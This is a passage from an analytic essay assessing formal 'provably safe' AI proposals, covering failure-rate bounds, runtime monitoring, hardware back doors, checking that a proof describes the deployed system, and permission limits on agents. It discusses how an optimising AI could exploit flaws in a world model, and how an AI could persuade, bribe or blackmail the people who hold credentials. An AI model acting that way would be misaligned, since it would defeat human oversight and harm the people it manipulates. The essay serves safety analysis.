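If ε is one in 1,000 and the system takes 1,000 steps, the bound is about 37%. To raise the bound to 99% over the same number of steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000. The framework also accepts limits on the failure rate that are above zero, although Dickson complains that advocates promise failure rates of zero.

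ε is hard to determine. Engineers can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, but an AI looking for the best plan doesn't limit itself to ordinary situations. If the model wrongly represents some drastic action as harmless and useful, the AI has a reason to choose that action. The same effect makes flawed statements common among the hard problems that provers solve. A value of ε measured in normal operation could therefore be far too low, and people would need a limit that holds for the situations the AI can bring about.

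Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be acting in a world that someone can model accurately. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect, so its success wouldn't give them a usable model.

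Their strongest reply is to keep checking the model while the system runs. After a first dose of 2 units, the pump's model predicts that at most 1.6 will remain an hour later. If a sensor measured 1.8, it would reveal the mistake five hours before the patient passed the limit, and the pump could stop in time. Where stopping is dangerous, as in a moving car, a simpler backup system has to take over and reach a safe state. Checking during operation works when errors show up early and the harm builds slowly. It works much less well for a virus that nobody can take back once it is released, or for an AI that gives no sign of trouble until it acts.

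Dalrymple and colleagues are right that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't justify calling the result guaranteed.

### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Someone who buys a DNA synthesis machine with a flawless proof also needs to know that the proof describes the machine they bought. Dickson points out that the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and that perhaps no inspection would be thorough enough to rule these out. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the system at all, and the company could publish a proof about one system and run another.

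Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs with very little trust, much as nuclear treaty verification has let states check each other's activities. This is one of the main political arguments for formal guarantees, but it is weaker because nobody can inspect a rival's data centre by checking a proof on their own computer. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continual physical inspections, which AI companies may refuse and which could create security risks of their own.

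Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated some of this. They want chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them, so that an altered machine could no longer prove its identity. They also cite an attack in which a hidden component on a chip stores charge until it opens a back door, and propose protected factories and hardware that is easier to inspect. These measures would make cheating harder, but each depends on more sensors, factories and assumptions. Ammann still lists the problem among those that need work. People who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

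The faults in lean-zip turned up outside the verified code, which suggests that attackers would concentrate on these joins. A proof that rules out one route of attack is still useful, as long as people don't mistake it for a proof about the whole system.

### What each proposal has to specify

The word "provable" covers proposals that ask very different things of the people who write the specifications.

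| Proposal | What people must specify | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe software | The program never uses memory outside its own space | The compiler and hardware |
| A secure login | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | Only the right people hold the credentials |
| A chip that works only in one region or until a set date | The permitted area or the date | The location sensor, the clock and the protection against tampering |
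| A bounded controller, such as the pump | The quantity stays within a limit | The limit and the model of the patient |
| A DNA machine with a fixed list | The machine makes nothing on the list | The list and the rule for matches |
| An AI medical adviser | What counts as good treatment | A model of the body and of what patients value |
| A general AI that never harms people | What counts as harm, to whom and compared with what | A model of people and society |

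The first four need only modest specifications, which people can state briefly, reuse across many systems and often test safely. These specifications do not require a formal account of human interests, although somebody has to choose the pump's limit with a patient's interests in mind. The DNA list falls in between because the rule is simple but its value depends on expert judgment about what to forbid. The last two put disputed questions about people's interests into the specification itself.

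A system can meet a simple specification and still fail to do what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A launch system could have met the login specification and still admitted anyone who guessed the code. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that AI will persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who hold the credentials, and a login system that meets its specification will accept a password obtained that way.

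They also suggest that a program should have access only to what it needs for its legitimate purpose. A computer can enforce a table of permissions exactly, but deciding what an AI research assistant legitimately needs is harder, especially if the research is new and the assistant keeps requesting more access.

For powerful AI, modest specifications are most useful as limits on what a system can do. People could prove, without understanding an agent's goals, that its software can't open a network connection, change its own permissions or run after its authorization expires. These few properties would protect against many kinds of failure. Of the proposals, I think these limits could make AI safer soonest.

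But people build capable AI to use its work. An agent confined to a sealed computer can still write a research plan or advise a city council, and somebody has to decide whether to act on what it writes. Access rules can't show that the advice is good. To prove that, people would need a formal account of their interests, which the modest proposals were designed to avoid.
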